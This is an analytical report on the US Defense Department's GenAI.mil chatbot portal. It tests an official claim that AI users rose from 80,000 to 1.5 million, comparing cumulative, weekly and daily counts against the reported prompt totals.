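# GenAI.mil adoption figures: the 1,775% growth claim and the share of Pentagon staff using AI

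## GenAI.mil and what was said about it in June 2026

GenAI.mil is the US Defense Department's web portal to commercial generative AI models, such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which produce text, computer code or images in response to typed prompts. The department opened the portal on 9 December 2025, for unclassified work only. On 12 June 2026 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that the number of people in the department using AI had grown from 80,000 to 1.5 million in about six months, which is an increase of 1,775%. Some news outlets reported 1.5 million daily users and others just 1.5 million users, while Fortune stressed that 1.5 million was still less than half of the workforce.

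The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, and many official documents about the portal use that name. President Trump authorized the name by executive order, but formally changing the department's name would require an act of Congress (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

### Who can use it, and for what

404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'* described the portal at its launch as "a custom chatbot interface for Google Gemini". Staff open the site on a work computer, type a question or upload a file, and get an answer, much as on the public version of Gemini. All military personnel, civilian employees and contractors are eligible. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out GenAI platform to all personnel, using Google’s Gemini* put their number at three million,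 the department's usual figure, though Michael spoke in June of three and a half million. Users also need a common access card, the department's smart identity card, and a connection to its nonclassified network, according to Lopez's *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (2025), written for the Pentagon's own news service.

Staff may enter controlled unclassified information into the portal, which is material that isn't secret but that law or policy bars the government from sharing freely. The launch announcement, the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), gives the site's security rating as Impact Level 5. Impact Levels are the department's scale for cloud services, and Level 5 is the highest authorization for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent. Staff may not enter secret or top secret material,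 and a green banner at the top of the page reminds them what they may and may not share.

Most of the work that officials describe is paperwork. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2026, *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), Michael said personnel were using the portal to draft reports and correspondence and to write and debug software. In June he added job descriptions and the reports that offices owe Congress each year. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists similar tasks for ChatGPT: summarizing policy documents, reviewing contracting papers, and preparing compliance checklists. Staff can also build "agents", which here means versions of the chatbot customized for a particular task. They had made more than 100,000 by the summer of 2026, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*.

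A few usage totals fit this picture of office work. CDO Magazine (2026), a trade publication for data executives, reported from a LinkedIn post by Michael's office that users had entered more than 57 million prompts and uploaded over 6.9 million documents. The post also listed some 870,000 agent sessions. These totals don't distinguish contract summaries from questions about software bugs or idle questions, and the descriptions of typical use come from the officials who run the portal and the companies that supply it. Michael limited his own description to office work. "We're talking about the average employee", he said in June, and not about troops in Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East.

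### How it opened and spread

Some Pentagon employees first saw GenAI.mil in a pop-up on their screens and wondered whether it was part of a cybersecurity test. By the next morning, Lopez wrote, posters around the building and an email from the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had made clear that it was not. Hegseth told every member of the department to log in, learn the tool and build it into their work immediately. "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day", he wrote, using the military's term for the fixed cycle of meetings and reports that a headquarters follows. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that his formal memorandum of 9 December gave the same instruction.

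The department head's instruction affects every later count because it gave staff a reason to open the site at least once, even if they had no work for it. Michael also promised on launch day that all three million people would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week, so the early growth reflected wider access as well as any change in how people chose to work. Training reached far fewer people. Michael said in June that 50,000 had signed up for an hour-long session with Google, about one for every 30 of the users he claimed, and that there was still a waiting list.

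By 2 February 2026, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their standard tool, DefenseScoop reported in *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Marine Corps sent a force-wide message, the Army, Air Force and Space Force announced the choice on social media, and a Navy spokesperson called GenAI "the mandated platform" for all of the Navy Department's users. The Air Force was closing NIPRGPT, its experimental chatbot, in favour of the new site, while the Army let its personnel keep some access to its existing AI models. The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton, though its personnel could reportedly reach GenAI.mil from their government devices.

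New models arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. Gemini was the only one at launch. On 22 December 2025 the department signed an agreement with xAI, which develops the Grok models, and aimed for a first deployment in early 2026 (Department of War, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*). A partnership with OpenAI followed in February. Some reporters mistook the agreements for deployments. *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reported that the site had already added Grok just before Christmas. In June OpenAI still expected to start in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*).

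The department finally launched ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on 31 August 2026. It presented ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Grok for Government as an aid for users such as acquisition staff doing market research. One official told Nextgov that Gemini suited searching and ChatGPT suited work on text (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

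Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude. That plan fell through after the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and a federal judge ruled the designation illegal in August 2026, Vincent reported. Anyone who had used a model on GenAI.mil by the time of the June figures had therefore used Gemini, and the models added later can't explain any of the growth Michael described.

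### Michael's remarks at the Hudson Institute

Emil Michael has been the under secretary for research and engineering, and so the department's chief technology officer, since May 2025. He was an executive at Uber until 2017, and before that served in government as a White House fellow and as a special assistant to Defense Secretary Robert Gates. GenAI.mil is a product of his office, whose AI Rapid Capabilities Cell led the launch. By then he had also taken over the department's previously independent Chief Digital and AI Office. He was therefore well placed to know the numbers and had an interest in how they looked. On launch day he told a conference that for the past five years the department "had very little to show in the way of AI", a judgement that a low starting figure supports.

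Michael gave the June figures at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, in a conversation with Dan Patt, a senior fellow there. The institute published a lightly edited machine transcript, *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). When Patt asked about AI strategy, Michael offered GenAI.mil as proof that his side had an action plan, whereas the previous administration had only papers. He said that one and a half million people were using AI "every day". *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users, while DefenseScoop's headline, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, gave no time period.

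That exchange and its coverage produced three claims. Michael said the number of AI users in the department rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Fortune emphasized that these users were still under half of the staff. The third claim is that the growth delivered efficiency, which Fortune tied to the promises of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, first associated with Elon Musk. Each claim needs different evidence, because even an accurate count of users cannot show that anyone saved time.

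### Three ways to count users

"Users" can mean at least three things, and for the same service one count can be several times as large as another. Cumulative users are everyone who has used the service at least once since it opened. Weekly users are those who use it at least once in a given week, and daily users are those who use it on a given day.

In a hypothetical office of 100 people, 60 have logged in to a new chatbot at least once. Thirty log in during an ordinary week, and 12 log in on a particular Tuesday.

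| Kind of count | People | Share of the office |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative users | 60 | 60% |
| Weekly users | 30 | 30% |
| Daily users | 12 | 12% |

The manager could truthfully tell a visitor that 60 people use the chatbot, but saying that 60 people use it every day would overstate daily use by a factor of five. Whether "most of the office" uses AI depends on which row she means.

A cumulative count never falls, because someone who tried the chatbot once in January stays in the total, whereas weekly and daily counts fall when people lose interest or go on holiday. The cumulative count also includes people who have left. If ten of the 60 leave the office and ten newcomers replace them, six of whom log in, the cumulative count rises to 66, but only 56 of the 100 people now in the office have ever used the chatbot. Because the military replaces part of its force every year, this gap widens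 the longer the portal stays open, unless the people doing the counting remove those who have left.

The public counts of GenAI.mil users come from officials' remarks and the department's own publicity. In February 2026 the Department of War announced more than one million "unique users" in a press release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In April an official at a technology conference referred to "discrete users", as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create agents* (2026). The Chief Digital and AI Office uses "unique active users" in the history on its website. "Unique" and "discrete" mean that each person is counted once, however often they return, but neither word specifies a period. "Active" normally implies one, such as a week or a month, but the office gave none for its figure.

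*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, Michael's deputy, told a conference in September 2026 that 1.7 million people "have used" the portal. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher weekly figure from another senior official. A weekly count cannot exceed a cumulative count taken at the same time, because everyone who uses a service in a given week has used it at least once. Mazol's figure may have been old, since the department's AI chief had already given 1.7 million at the start of the summer, or the two officials may have been counting different things.

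The department appears never to have published a definition of a GenAI.mil user, or a dataset of logins by day, week or branch. It could probably produce both, since access requires a personal identity card, which should let the department count people rather than just devices. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the department to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He also gave the AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast it was deploying AI in its flagship projects, which include GenAI.mil, and ordered reports at least monthly after that, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. None of those reports appears to be public.

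## Where the starting figure of 80,000 comes from

The starting figure of 80,000 comes from officials' public statements, and there is no published usage data to check it against. Officials agree on the number, but Emil Michael and his deputy, James Mazol, have between them dated it anywhere from January to December 2025. Some reporters attributed it to GenAI.mil itself, which did not open until December 2025.

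### The dates officials gave

Michael was using the 80,000 figure a month before he spoke at the Hudson Institute. In May 2026 he sat on a panel at Special Operations Forces Week, an annual convention in Tampa, Florida. According to a Department of War (2026) news story about the panel, the department had "an average of about 80,000 AI-users" before he took the job nearly a year earlier, so the figure dates from spring 2025 or before. The same story included the 1,775% increase that Fortune later put in its headline, but over "the past calendar year" rather than six months.

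Michael gave a looser date in his opening statement to a House subcommittee, also in May. He told members that GenAI.mil had attracted 1.4 million people in five months and that before then the department had "only had 80,000 users using AI in the whole department", according to the transcript in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*. That figure could date from any time before 9 December 2025. The statement is more useful for showing the figure's scope, because Michael was plainly counting people across the department who used any AI tool.

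Michael gave the most precise version in June, when he said at the Hudson Institute that there were 80,000 users "in December of 2025, so less than six months ago". Dating that count to December instead of the spring halves the growth period, making the same rise look twice as fast.

In September 2026, Mazol told a conference that "roughly 80,000 people" had been using generative AI "when we came in in the second Trump administration", which began in January 2025. According to Harper, he immediately added that they had been using "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory "and other places".

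These dates can all be right only if the number of users was about the same in January, in the spring and in December 2025. But Michael gave a lower number in August. Aerospace America reported that he told the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, that fewer than 50,000 of the department's three million people were using some form of AI in their jobs. Vergun (2025), in *DOD Official Says AI, Other Innovations Will Transform Future Warfighting*, dates the speech to 27 August 2025. If Mazol's January figure and Michael's December figure are both correct, AI use fell by more than a third between January and August and then recovered by the end of the year.

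That is possible, since the Army cut off access to one popular chatbot in April, but a simpler explanation is that at least one of the dates is wrong. December fits the August remark most easily, since use would then have grown from under 50,000 to 80,000 in a little over three months. Shortly before GenAI.mil opened, Michael still described use as low. "We're vastly under utilizing AI relative to the general population", he told the Reagan National Defense Forum, in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025). He gave no figure in that answer.

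### Why the 80,000 were not GenAI.mil users

Reporters who covered the Hudson event reported the same sentence in three different ways. DefenseScoop stayed close to Michael's words and reported that there were just 80,000 AI users in December. In Fortune, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) described them as personnel using "commercial AI tools" as of that month. Michael had not called the tools commercial, and Mazol's later remark about homebrew models makes the word doubtful.

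Two other articles recast the figure as a count of GenAI.mil's own users. *1.5 Million DoD Workers Using Military AI Program Daily* (2026), an unsigned article that appears to be a copy of a Business Insider story, reported that the portal had 80,000 users when it opened and that the department launched Gemini afterwards. Constantin, writing for The Next Web, gave the same account in more detail, saying that adoption of GenAI.mil was low at first because staff were confused about it, and that the arrival of Gemini was "the turning point".

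But Gemini was on the portal from the day it opened, as the Department of War and DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) both reported at the time. So 80,000 people can't have been on the portal waiting for a better model.

The mistake is understandable. Dan Patt had asked specifically about GenAI.mil, and Michael gave a figure for "users" without saying what they used. He then complained that "it wasn't really clear where to go for it", and only after that mentioned launching Gemini. Anyone who heard the answer without the House testimony could think he was describing a single product that struggled at first.

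His complaint fits the time before the portal much better. In 2025, staff had several chatbots from different military services, under different rules. In December, the defense secretary told them all which site to use. The later counts also make a slow start unlikely. An official told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil had had 1.1 million unique users by 2 February 2026, less than eight weeks after it opened.

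The statements line up as follows.

| Who gave the figure | When | Date given for the 80,000 | What the 80,000 were using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael, at the special operations convention (Department of War) | May 2026 | Before he took the job in May 2025 | AI, across the department |
| Michael, to the House subcommittee (Rev) | May 2026 | Before GenAI.mil | AI, "in the whole department" |
| Michael, at the Hudson Institute | June 2026 | December 2025 | Not stated |
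| DefenseScoop | June 2026 | December 2025 | AI |
| Rogelberg, for Fortune | June 2026 | December 2025 | Commercial AI tools |
| *1.5 Million DoD Workers Using Military AI Program Daily* | June 2026 | GenAI.mil's launch | GenAI.mil, before Gemini |
| Constantin, for The Next Web | June 2026 | GenAI.mil's launch | GenAI.mil, before Gemini |
| Mazol (Harper) | September 2026 | January 2025 | Generative AI, including the Air Force laboratory's models |

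No official in the table ties the 80,000 to GenAI.mil. In three of their four statements, Michael and Mazol date the figure to before the portal launched or before Michael arrived, and the Hudson remark is compatible with that. The figure therefore very probably counts people who used the department's earlier tools, the best known of which was NIPRGPT.

### NIPRGPT and the other earlier tools

The Air Force Research Laboratory opened its NIPRGPT chatbot in June 2024. The name combines NIPRNet, the military's network for unclassified work, with GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT. As commercial chatbots spread, Air Force leaders wanted to give troops an approved one so that troops wouldn't paste sensitive material into public websites. The laboratory also wanted to find out how much demand there was, and for what uses, before the Air Force bought anything.

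It built the chatbot on customized versions of publicly available models. The Air Force never disclosed which models it used, but they reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The distinction between "homebrew" and "commercial" tools was therefore unclear from the start, so Fortune's wording may be less wrong than it looks.

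In September 2024, three months after the opening, the laboratory announced that more than 80,000 airmen and Space Force guardians had "experimented" with NIPRGPT, Military Times reported. They came from a range of jobs and used it for tasks from writing to coding. Alexis Bonnell, the laboratory's chief information officer, had told reporters in July that most users were connecting the chatbot to their own documents through retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a set of files for passages relevant to a question and passes them to the model, which bases its answer on them. Setting that up takes more commitment than typing in one question, but Bonnell was describing the keen early users of a tool that was about a month old.

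The total had risen by December 2025, when an Air Force spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* that more than 700,000 people across the Defense Department had used NIPRGPT during its development and pilot phase. This cumulative count covered a wider group than the laboratory's 2024 count, because people in the other services could use the chatbot too.

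The Army was the main exception to this spread. In April 2025 it blocked NIPRGPT from its networks, citing concerns about cybersecurity and data governance. Gabriel Chiulli, a technology chief at the Army's cloud agency, said at the time that the Army was moving from experiments to full implementation and wanted "guardrails in place for how we're doing AI for real", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

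The Army had developed its own chatbot, CamoGPT. In 2024 it also began experimenting with Ask Sage, a generative AI platform, and had integrated it into its operations by September. The Navy had introduced Amelia, a conversational program for technical support, in 2023. Neither Military Times nor Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a user count for any of the three. Use was also heavier in some places than in others. Michael told the Reagan forum that Indo-Pacific Command, which runs US military operations across the Pacific, had adopted AI faster than any other part of the department.

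To count AI users "in the whole department", someone would have had to add up the users of all these systems, counting anyone who used more than one only once. No official has said that anyone did this. The count would also have missed staff who used public chatbots at work without permission, which NIPRGPT's creators had hoped to prevent. Michael said at Hudson that employees had been using AI "in their private lives" before GenAI.mil opened, but nobody knows how many had also been using it at work without permission.

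NIPRGPT closed on 31 December 2025, sooner than the Air Force had planned. A memo from the service's data and AI office gave users three weeks to move their work to GenAI.mil or another approved system, and DefenseScoop noted that the service hadn't given them a tool to export their data. Some of GenAI.mil's early users would thus count as new to the portal even though they already used AI at work.

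### What the number probably measured

If the 80,000 was meant to include everyone in the department who had ever used generative AI for work, it was far too low by December 2025, because NIPRGPT alone had reached almost nine times as many people. The Air Force had reasons to quote a large number for a product it was closing, and Michael had reasons to prefer a small one, but the gap is too wide to be explained by rounding or enthusiasm. The 80,000 was either an old number or a count of something narrower than everyone who had tried a chatbot.

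The 80,000 may be an old figure from the Air Force laboratory, whose count in September 2024 was also 80,000. That was the most prominent public count of military chatbot users when the second Trump administration took office four months later. Mazol dates his 80,000 to when the administration took office and mentions the laboratory in his next sentence. Someone briefing the new leadership could have taken the figure from the press, and the leadership could have kept using it in speeches.

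The match is suggestive but isn't proof, because two round numbers can easily coincide. The laboratory was counting only airmen and guardians, whereas Michael and Mazol were talking about the whole department. The figure would also have been out of date by the time the administration arrived. If NIPRGPT had grown steadily between the two public counts, it would have gained about 41,000 users a month, passing 240,000 by January 2025 and 400,000 by the time Michael started in May. Michael is also unlikely to have been relying on the laboratory's count in August, when he told an audience of defense contractors that fewer than 50,000 people were using AI.

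The 80,000 may instead have been regular users. The best evidence is the word "average" in the Pentagon's May story, since it is normal to average daily, weekly or monthly users but there is little point in averaging a cumulative count. Michael's August remark also suggests regular use, because he was talking about people who were using AI in their job duties at the time rather than everyone who had tried it. However, "average" is the story's paraphrase, and Michael may have meant only "roughly".

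On this reading, the two NIPRGPT-era numbers no longer conflict, and Michael's claim is defensible. Of the 700,000 people who tried an experimental chatbot over 18 months, perhaps 80,000 were still using it or something like it in a typical week or month. That would be about one in nine, a believable rate for a pilot that one service had blocked and that nobody had promised to make permanent. Even on GenAI.mil, which the defense secretary urged everyone to use daily, Mazol put near-daily users at about half a million of the 1.7 million who had tried it.

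Michael could fairly add that regular use is what matters. A manager would not count an airman who asked NIPRGPT one question in July 2024 as "using AI" in December 2025. Michael had also already given a number of the same order in August, more than three months before GenAI.mil had any growth to promote. Aerospace America reported that he told the same audience he planned to track "increase in usership", so his office may well have had a proper count by December.

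Neither explanation fits everything the two men have said. If the 80,000 was an old NIPRGPT count, then "average" was a mistake and the August figure came from somewhere else. If it was a count of regular users in late 2025, then Mazol's date is wrong, and so is the one in the Pentagon's May story. The second explanation seems slightly more likely because it requires only that officials were careless about dates, while the first requires them to have mistaken one service's old total for the whole department's current one.

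If this defence is right and the 80,000 were regular users, however, they should be compared with the number of regular users in June 2026. In an announcement that month about moving another tool to the site, the Department of War (2026) wrote that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" GenAI.mil, which is a cumulative count. If the right comparison is instead between everyone who had tried AI by each date, the starting figure has to be at least 700,000. Michael can't consistently use both the low starting count and the broad definition of a user.

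The Air Force could probably settle much of this by releasing the number of people who used NIPRGPT in each month of 2025, which would show whether the monthly total was ever near 80,000, and when. Its spokesperson said the chatbot had been "instrumental in collecting real-world usage data", which the service used to inform the department's wider AI strategy.

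## Whether 1.5 million people used it daily or had used it at least once

The 1.5 million figure was almost certainly the number of people who had used GenAI.mil at least once by June 2026. Probably less than half that many used it on an ordinary day. Reporters who wrote about daily users were repeating Emil Michael, who did say "every day". But less than a month earlier he had told senators that 1.4 million people "have used" the department's tools, and those people had sent too few prompts for most of them to be daily users. In September his deputy put the number of near-daily users at about half a million.

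### Michael's words and how the press reported them

At the Hudson Institute on 12 June, Michael said that "one and a half million people" out of three and a half million were "using AI every day". The Hudson Institute's transcript is machine-generated and might contain errors, but DefenseScoop printed the same sentence in its own report, so he very probably said it.

Taken strictly, "every day" means that 1.5 million people in the department used AI on any given day, including weekends. People also use the phrase loosely for anything that has become routine, and Michael's answer fits that sense better. He compared the 1.5 million with 80,000 "users" without giving a period for the 80,000. The tasks he then described, such as writing a job description or drafting an office's required annual report to Congress, come up only occasionally. The defense secretary had also told staff in December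 to use AI "every single day", so Michael may have been repeating the department's goal rather than a measurement.

Michael said "AI" and not "GenAI.mil", so he may have been including the department's other AI tools. But Dan Patt had just asked him about GenAI.mil, and at least one of the best-known alternatives has far fewer users. Harper reported that the Maven Smart System, the department's AI-enabled command software, had more than 100,000 users in September. Many of them probably used GenAI.mil as well.

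News outlets described the time period differently. Constantin, in The Next Web, wrote of "1.5 million daily users" and added that "daily usage surged" once Gemini arrived, although Michael had given no earlier daily figure for comparison. The unsigned article that appears to copy Business Insider's story, *1.5 Million DoD Workers Using Military AI Program Daily*, has "daily" in its headline but opens by saying only that the number of workers using the platform had surged to 1.5 million.

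DefenseScoop's headline was "1.5M people use GenAI.mil", and "every day" appeared only in a quotation further down. Fortune (2026) wrote that the number of personnel using commercial AI tools had grown to 1.5 million, but did not say how often they used them. TechRadar summarized *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) by saying that 1.5 million workers "now use" the portal.

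The verb "use" is also ambiguous, because it covers both someone who opens the site each morning and someone who opened it once in January. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, had said that 1.7 million people "have used GenAI.mil", but Harper's September story opens by calling them the 1.7 million personnel "who use" it. The story didn't misquote Mazol, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence would have mistaken a cumulative count for a count of current users.

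### The official counts from February to September

Officials gave about a dozen counts of GenAI.mil users in 2026, and Michael's testimony in May is the most useful for interpreting what he said in June. On 19 May, 24 days before the Hudson event, he told a Senate subcommittee that 1.4 million of the department's three million members "have used our GenAI tools" (official transcript, Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). Five days earlier, he had given a House subcommittee a written figure of "over 1.4 million unique users".

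For 1.5 million people to be using the portal daily by 12 June, all of those 1.4 million and 100,000 newcomers would have had to become daily users within 24 days. The 1.4 million would have included people on leave or at sea, people who tried the site in December and disliked it, and probably some who had since left the department.

CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gave a total of 1.3 million on 22 May, but took the number from a LinkedIn post by Michael's office. The post was probably older than his 14 May testimony, because the total had passed 1.4 million by then. Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reported the July figure a few days before Edwards rounded it to 1.7 million.

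| Date in 2026 | Who gave the count | Number | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | A Pentagon official (DefenseScoop) | 1.1 million | "unique users" to date |
| February | Department of War | Over 1 million | "unique users" |
| 23 April | Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary (DefenseScoop) | Over 1.2 million | Discrete users |
| Before 22 May | Michael's office (CDO Magazine) | 1.3 million | Users |
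| 14 May | Michael, in written testimony | Over 1.4 million | "unique users" |
| 19 May | Michael, to senators (Senate Armed Services Committee) | 1.4 million | "have used our GenAI tools" |
| 12 June | Michael, at the Hudson Institute | 1.5 million | "using AI every day" |
| Late June | Department of War | Over 1.6 million | "have used GenAI.mil" |
| 2 July | Kelley | Almost 1.7 million | Users |
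| 6 July | Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief (Edwards) | 1.7 million | Users |
| 22 September | Mazol (Harper) | 1.7 million | "have used GenAI.mil" |
| 24 September | The Pentagon's top AI officer (Graham) | Over 2 million | Users "in one week" |

The 1.5 million figure that Michael gave at the Hudson Institute fits a cumulative count. A straight line between the counts of 19 May and late June passes through about 1.5 million on 12 June. The department had also used the figure before then. Its news story about the special operations convention in May included the 1,775% increase, which takes 80,000 to exactly 1.5 million. Michael therefore probably quoted a total that his staff were already using and added "every day" as he spoke.

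The department's later announcement, in late June, is also evidence against the daily reading, because it again referred to people who "have used" the portal. If 1.5 million people had been using GenAI.mil every day, the department would probably have said so, since that is much more impressive than 1.5 million people having used it at least once.

The steady rise in the counts up to July is weaker evidence, because a growing service's daily count would also rise over most periods of a few weeks.

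The cumulative count is the right one for some purposes, such as judging how widely a tool has spread. Michael argued in his written testimony that no other advanced AI tool had ever spread so quickly or so widely among federal employees. GenAI.mil did reach a lot of people, with 1.4 million trying it in five months. But the count is a poor guide to how much of the department's daily work involves AI.

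### What the number of prompts allows

Michael and his office also released the number of prompts people had sent, which allows a check that doesn't depend on anyone's wording. Anyone who uses a chatbot on a given day sends it at least one prompt, so that day's users can't outnumber that day's prompts.

Officials gave three totals for prompts that spring. The LinkedIn post listed more than 57 million for 1.3 million users, or about 44 per user. Michael's written testimony listed over 65 million for 1.4 million users, or about 46 each. In his spoken testimony to the House subcommittee the same day, he put the total at over 69 million, or about 49 each, according to Rev. His staff had presumably finished the written version some days earlier. Over five months, 46 to 49 prompts per user is about one every three days.

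The post's other totals also suggest light use by most people. Users had uploaded 6.9 million documents, which is about five per person, or roughly one a month. The 870,000 agent sessions average fewer than one per person.

The highest prompt total is the most generous to Michael. There were 156 days between the launch and the House hearing, so:

69,000,000 prompts ÷ 156 days ≈ 442,000 prompts a day

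The average number of daily users over those five months therefore can't have been much above 442,000, even if each sent only one prompt a day. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have sent 69 million prompts in 46 days.

Dividing by calendar days understates the ceiling for working days, since office workers are mostly off at weekends. The period had about 110 working days. If people sent all 69 million prompts on those days, the ceiling rises to an average of about 627,000 users a day.

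The true average must have been even lower, because people who ask a chatbot to draft a memo usually ask for changes afterward. How much lower depends on how many prompts a typical user sends on the days they use the portal. The numbers in the left-hand column below are assumptions.

| Prompts per person on a day of use | Average users per working day, December to mid-May |
|---|---|
| 1 | 627,000 |
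| 2 | 314,000 |
| 5 | 125,000 |
| 10 | 63,000 |

If each user sent two prompts a day, the average number of daily users would be about a fifth of 1.5 million. With five prompts each, which would be a short conversation, it would be about a twelfth.

The five-month average in this calculation could hide a sharp rise towards the end, and the number of people who had tried the portal was still growing. But GenAI.mil had already reached 1.1 million users by 2 February, so more than three-quarters of the people in the May total had at least 100 days of the period left to send prompts if they were using it daily.

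The department also wrote in its late June announcement that personnel had generated "tens of millions of prompts" in the portal's first six months, which ended on 9 June. If 1.5 million people had used GenAI.mil on each of the 17 working days between the House hearing and that date, the total would have reached about 94 million at one prompt per person per day, or about 120 million at two. "Tens of millions" could just about describe 94 million, but it would be an odd way to describe 120 million in an announcement meant to show the portal's popularity. The wording doesn't rule out a surge that began only days before Michael spoke.

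The prompt totals may also leave out some activity, since the department doesn't appear to have explained what it counts as a prompt. Someone might upload a file or open an agent without adding to the total. But even adding every document and agent session in the LinkedIn post to its 57 million prompts gives just under 65 million, about 14% more. If 1.5 million people had used the portal every working day up to mid-May, the total would have been at least 165 million.

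The ceiling would be completely invalid only if the department counts people who open the site without typing anything. An office could produce thousands of such "users" a day by making GenAI.mil its browsers' home page. But those people would not be using AI in any ordinary sense, and Michael said the people he counted were using it.

### The half-million power users

Mazol appears to have given the first official estimate of near-daily use on 22 September. After saying that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, he told the DefenseTalks conference that about half a million of them were "power users". He meant people who seem to use generative AI "pretty much every day to do their jobs", Harper reported. Michael's remark in June had merged these two groups.

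If the same proportion held in June, about 440,000 of the 1.5 million were near-daily users, and Michael's figure was more than three times the actual number. But the proportion may well have been different then, because staff had only Gemini in June, and ChatGPT and Grok had been available for three weeks by the time of Mazol's speech.

The number of daily users also differs somewhat from the number of power users, because some power users will be on leave on any given day and some occasional users will log in. If each of the other 1.2 million people used the portal on one working day in ten, they would add about 120,000 users to an average working day. That would bring the daily total for September to around 600,000, still far below 1.5 million.

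Mazol's half million was an estimate. He introduced it with "I would say" and described what people "seem to be" doing. Harper's report doesn't define "power user", which might mean someone who logs in at least four days a week or just someone in the busiest third of accounts.

The spring prompt totals suggest that the group was either much smaller before the summer or sent few prompts. If half a million people had each sent one prompt every working day, they would have accounted for 55 million of the 69 million prompts sent by mid-May, leaving 14 million for the other 900,000 users. At ten prompts a day, which seems modest for someone who relies on a chatbot for work, it would have taken only 63,000 people to send all 69 million.

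Half a million power users in September could still be right if use grew quickly over the summer. At five prompts each, they would be sending 2.5 million prompts per working day, four times the average for the first five months. New models and more practice could plausibly produce such an increase. A prompt total for September would be a good test of Mazol's estimate, but he doesn't seem to have given one.

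The department has practical reasons to track this kind of use. At the same conference, Stanley said he was worried about computing capacity: "We don't have the capacity." He wanted models of the right size for each job to reduce the cost of inference, which means running a model to answer a request. That cost depends on how many requests people send and how much computing each one needs. Someone who tried GenAI.mil once in December and never came back no longer adds to that cost but still counts towards the 1.7 million.

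### More than two million users in one week

Two days after Mazol's speech, Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer, a post Stanley holds, said GenAI.mil had seen more than two million users in one week. The cumulative total must then have been above two million, so Mazol's figure of 1.7 million was probably out of date.

New people had probably logged in during the eleven weeks since Stanley gave the same number, especially after the department added ChatGPT and Grok. The cumulative total rose from 1.4 million to almost 1.7 million between 14 May and 2 July, or by about 6,000 people a day. At that pace it would have reached about 2.2 million by the time Mazol spoke.

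An outdated figure explains only part of the gap, however. If 2.2 million people had ever used the portal and more than two million of them used it in a single week, at least nine in ten of those who had ever used it did so that week. Hardly any workplace software is used that regularly, and the cumulative total may include people who have left the department.

The launch of the new models could have made usage unusually high that week. ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot, so many people who had never used GenAI.mil, or had stopped using it, may have logged in to see the department's version. In that case, the cumulative total would have risen well above 2.2 million, and the weekly figure would be a peak rather than typical usage.

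The new models also made it possible to count the same person twice. Until 31 August the portal had only Gemini, so every portal user was a Gemini user. If the department now adds up the weekly users of each model, someone who uses both Gemini and ChatGPT in the same week is counted twice. There is no direct evidence that the department does this, and it should be able to avoid it because staff log in with identity cards.

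A simpler possibility is that two million was the new cumulative total, and that the mention of one week referred to when the portal passed that total or how busy the portal had been. That would fit the growth since May almost exactly. It would also mean that an official or a reporter had confused two kinds of count, as Michael appears to have done in June.

Even if Graham's figure is exactly right, it doesn't imply 1.5 million daily users. Suppose two million people used GenAI.mil in a week, and half a million of them were Mazol's power users, who logged in every working day. If the other 1.5 million logged in on one or two days each, they would add 300,000 to 600,000 users to an average working day, for a daily total of 800,000 to 1.1 million. For the total to reach 1.5 million, those other users would have to log in more than three days a week on average, and most of them would then be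 close to being power users.

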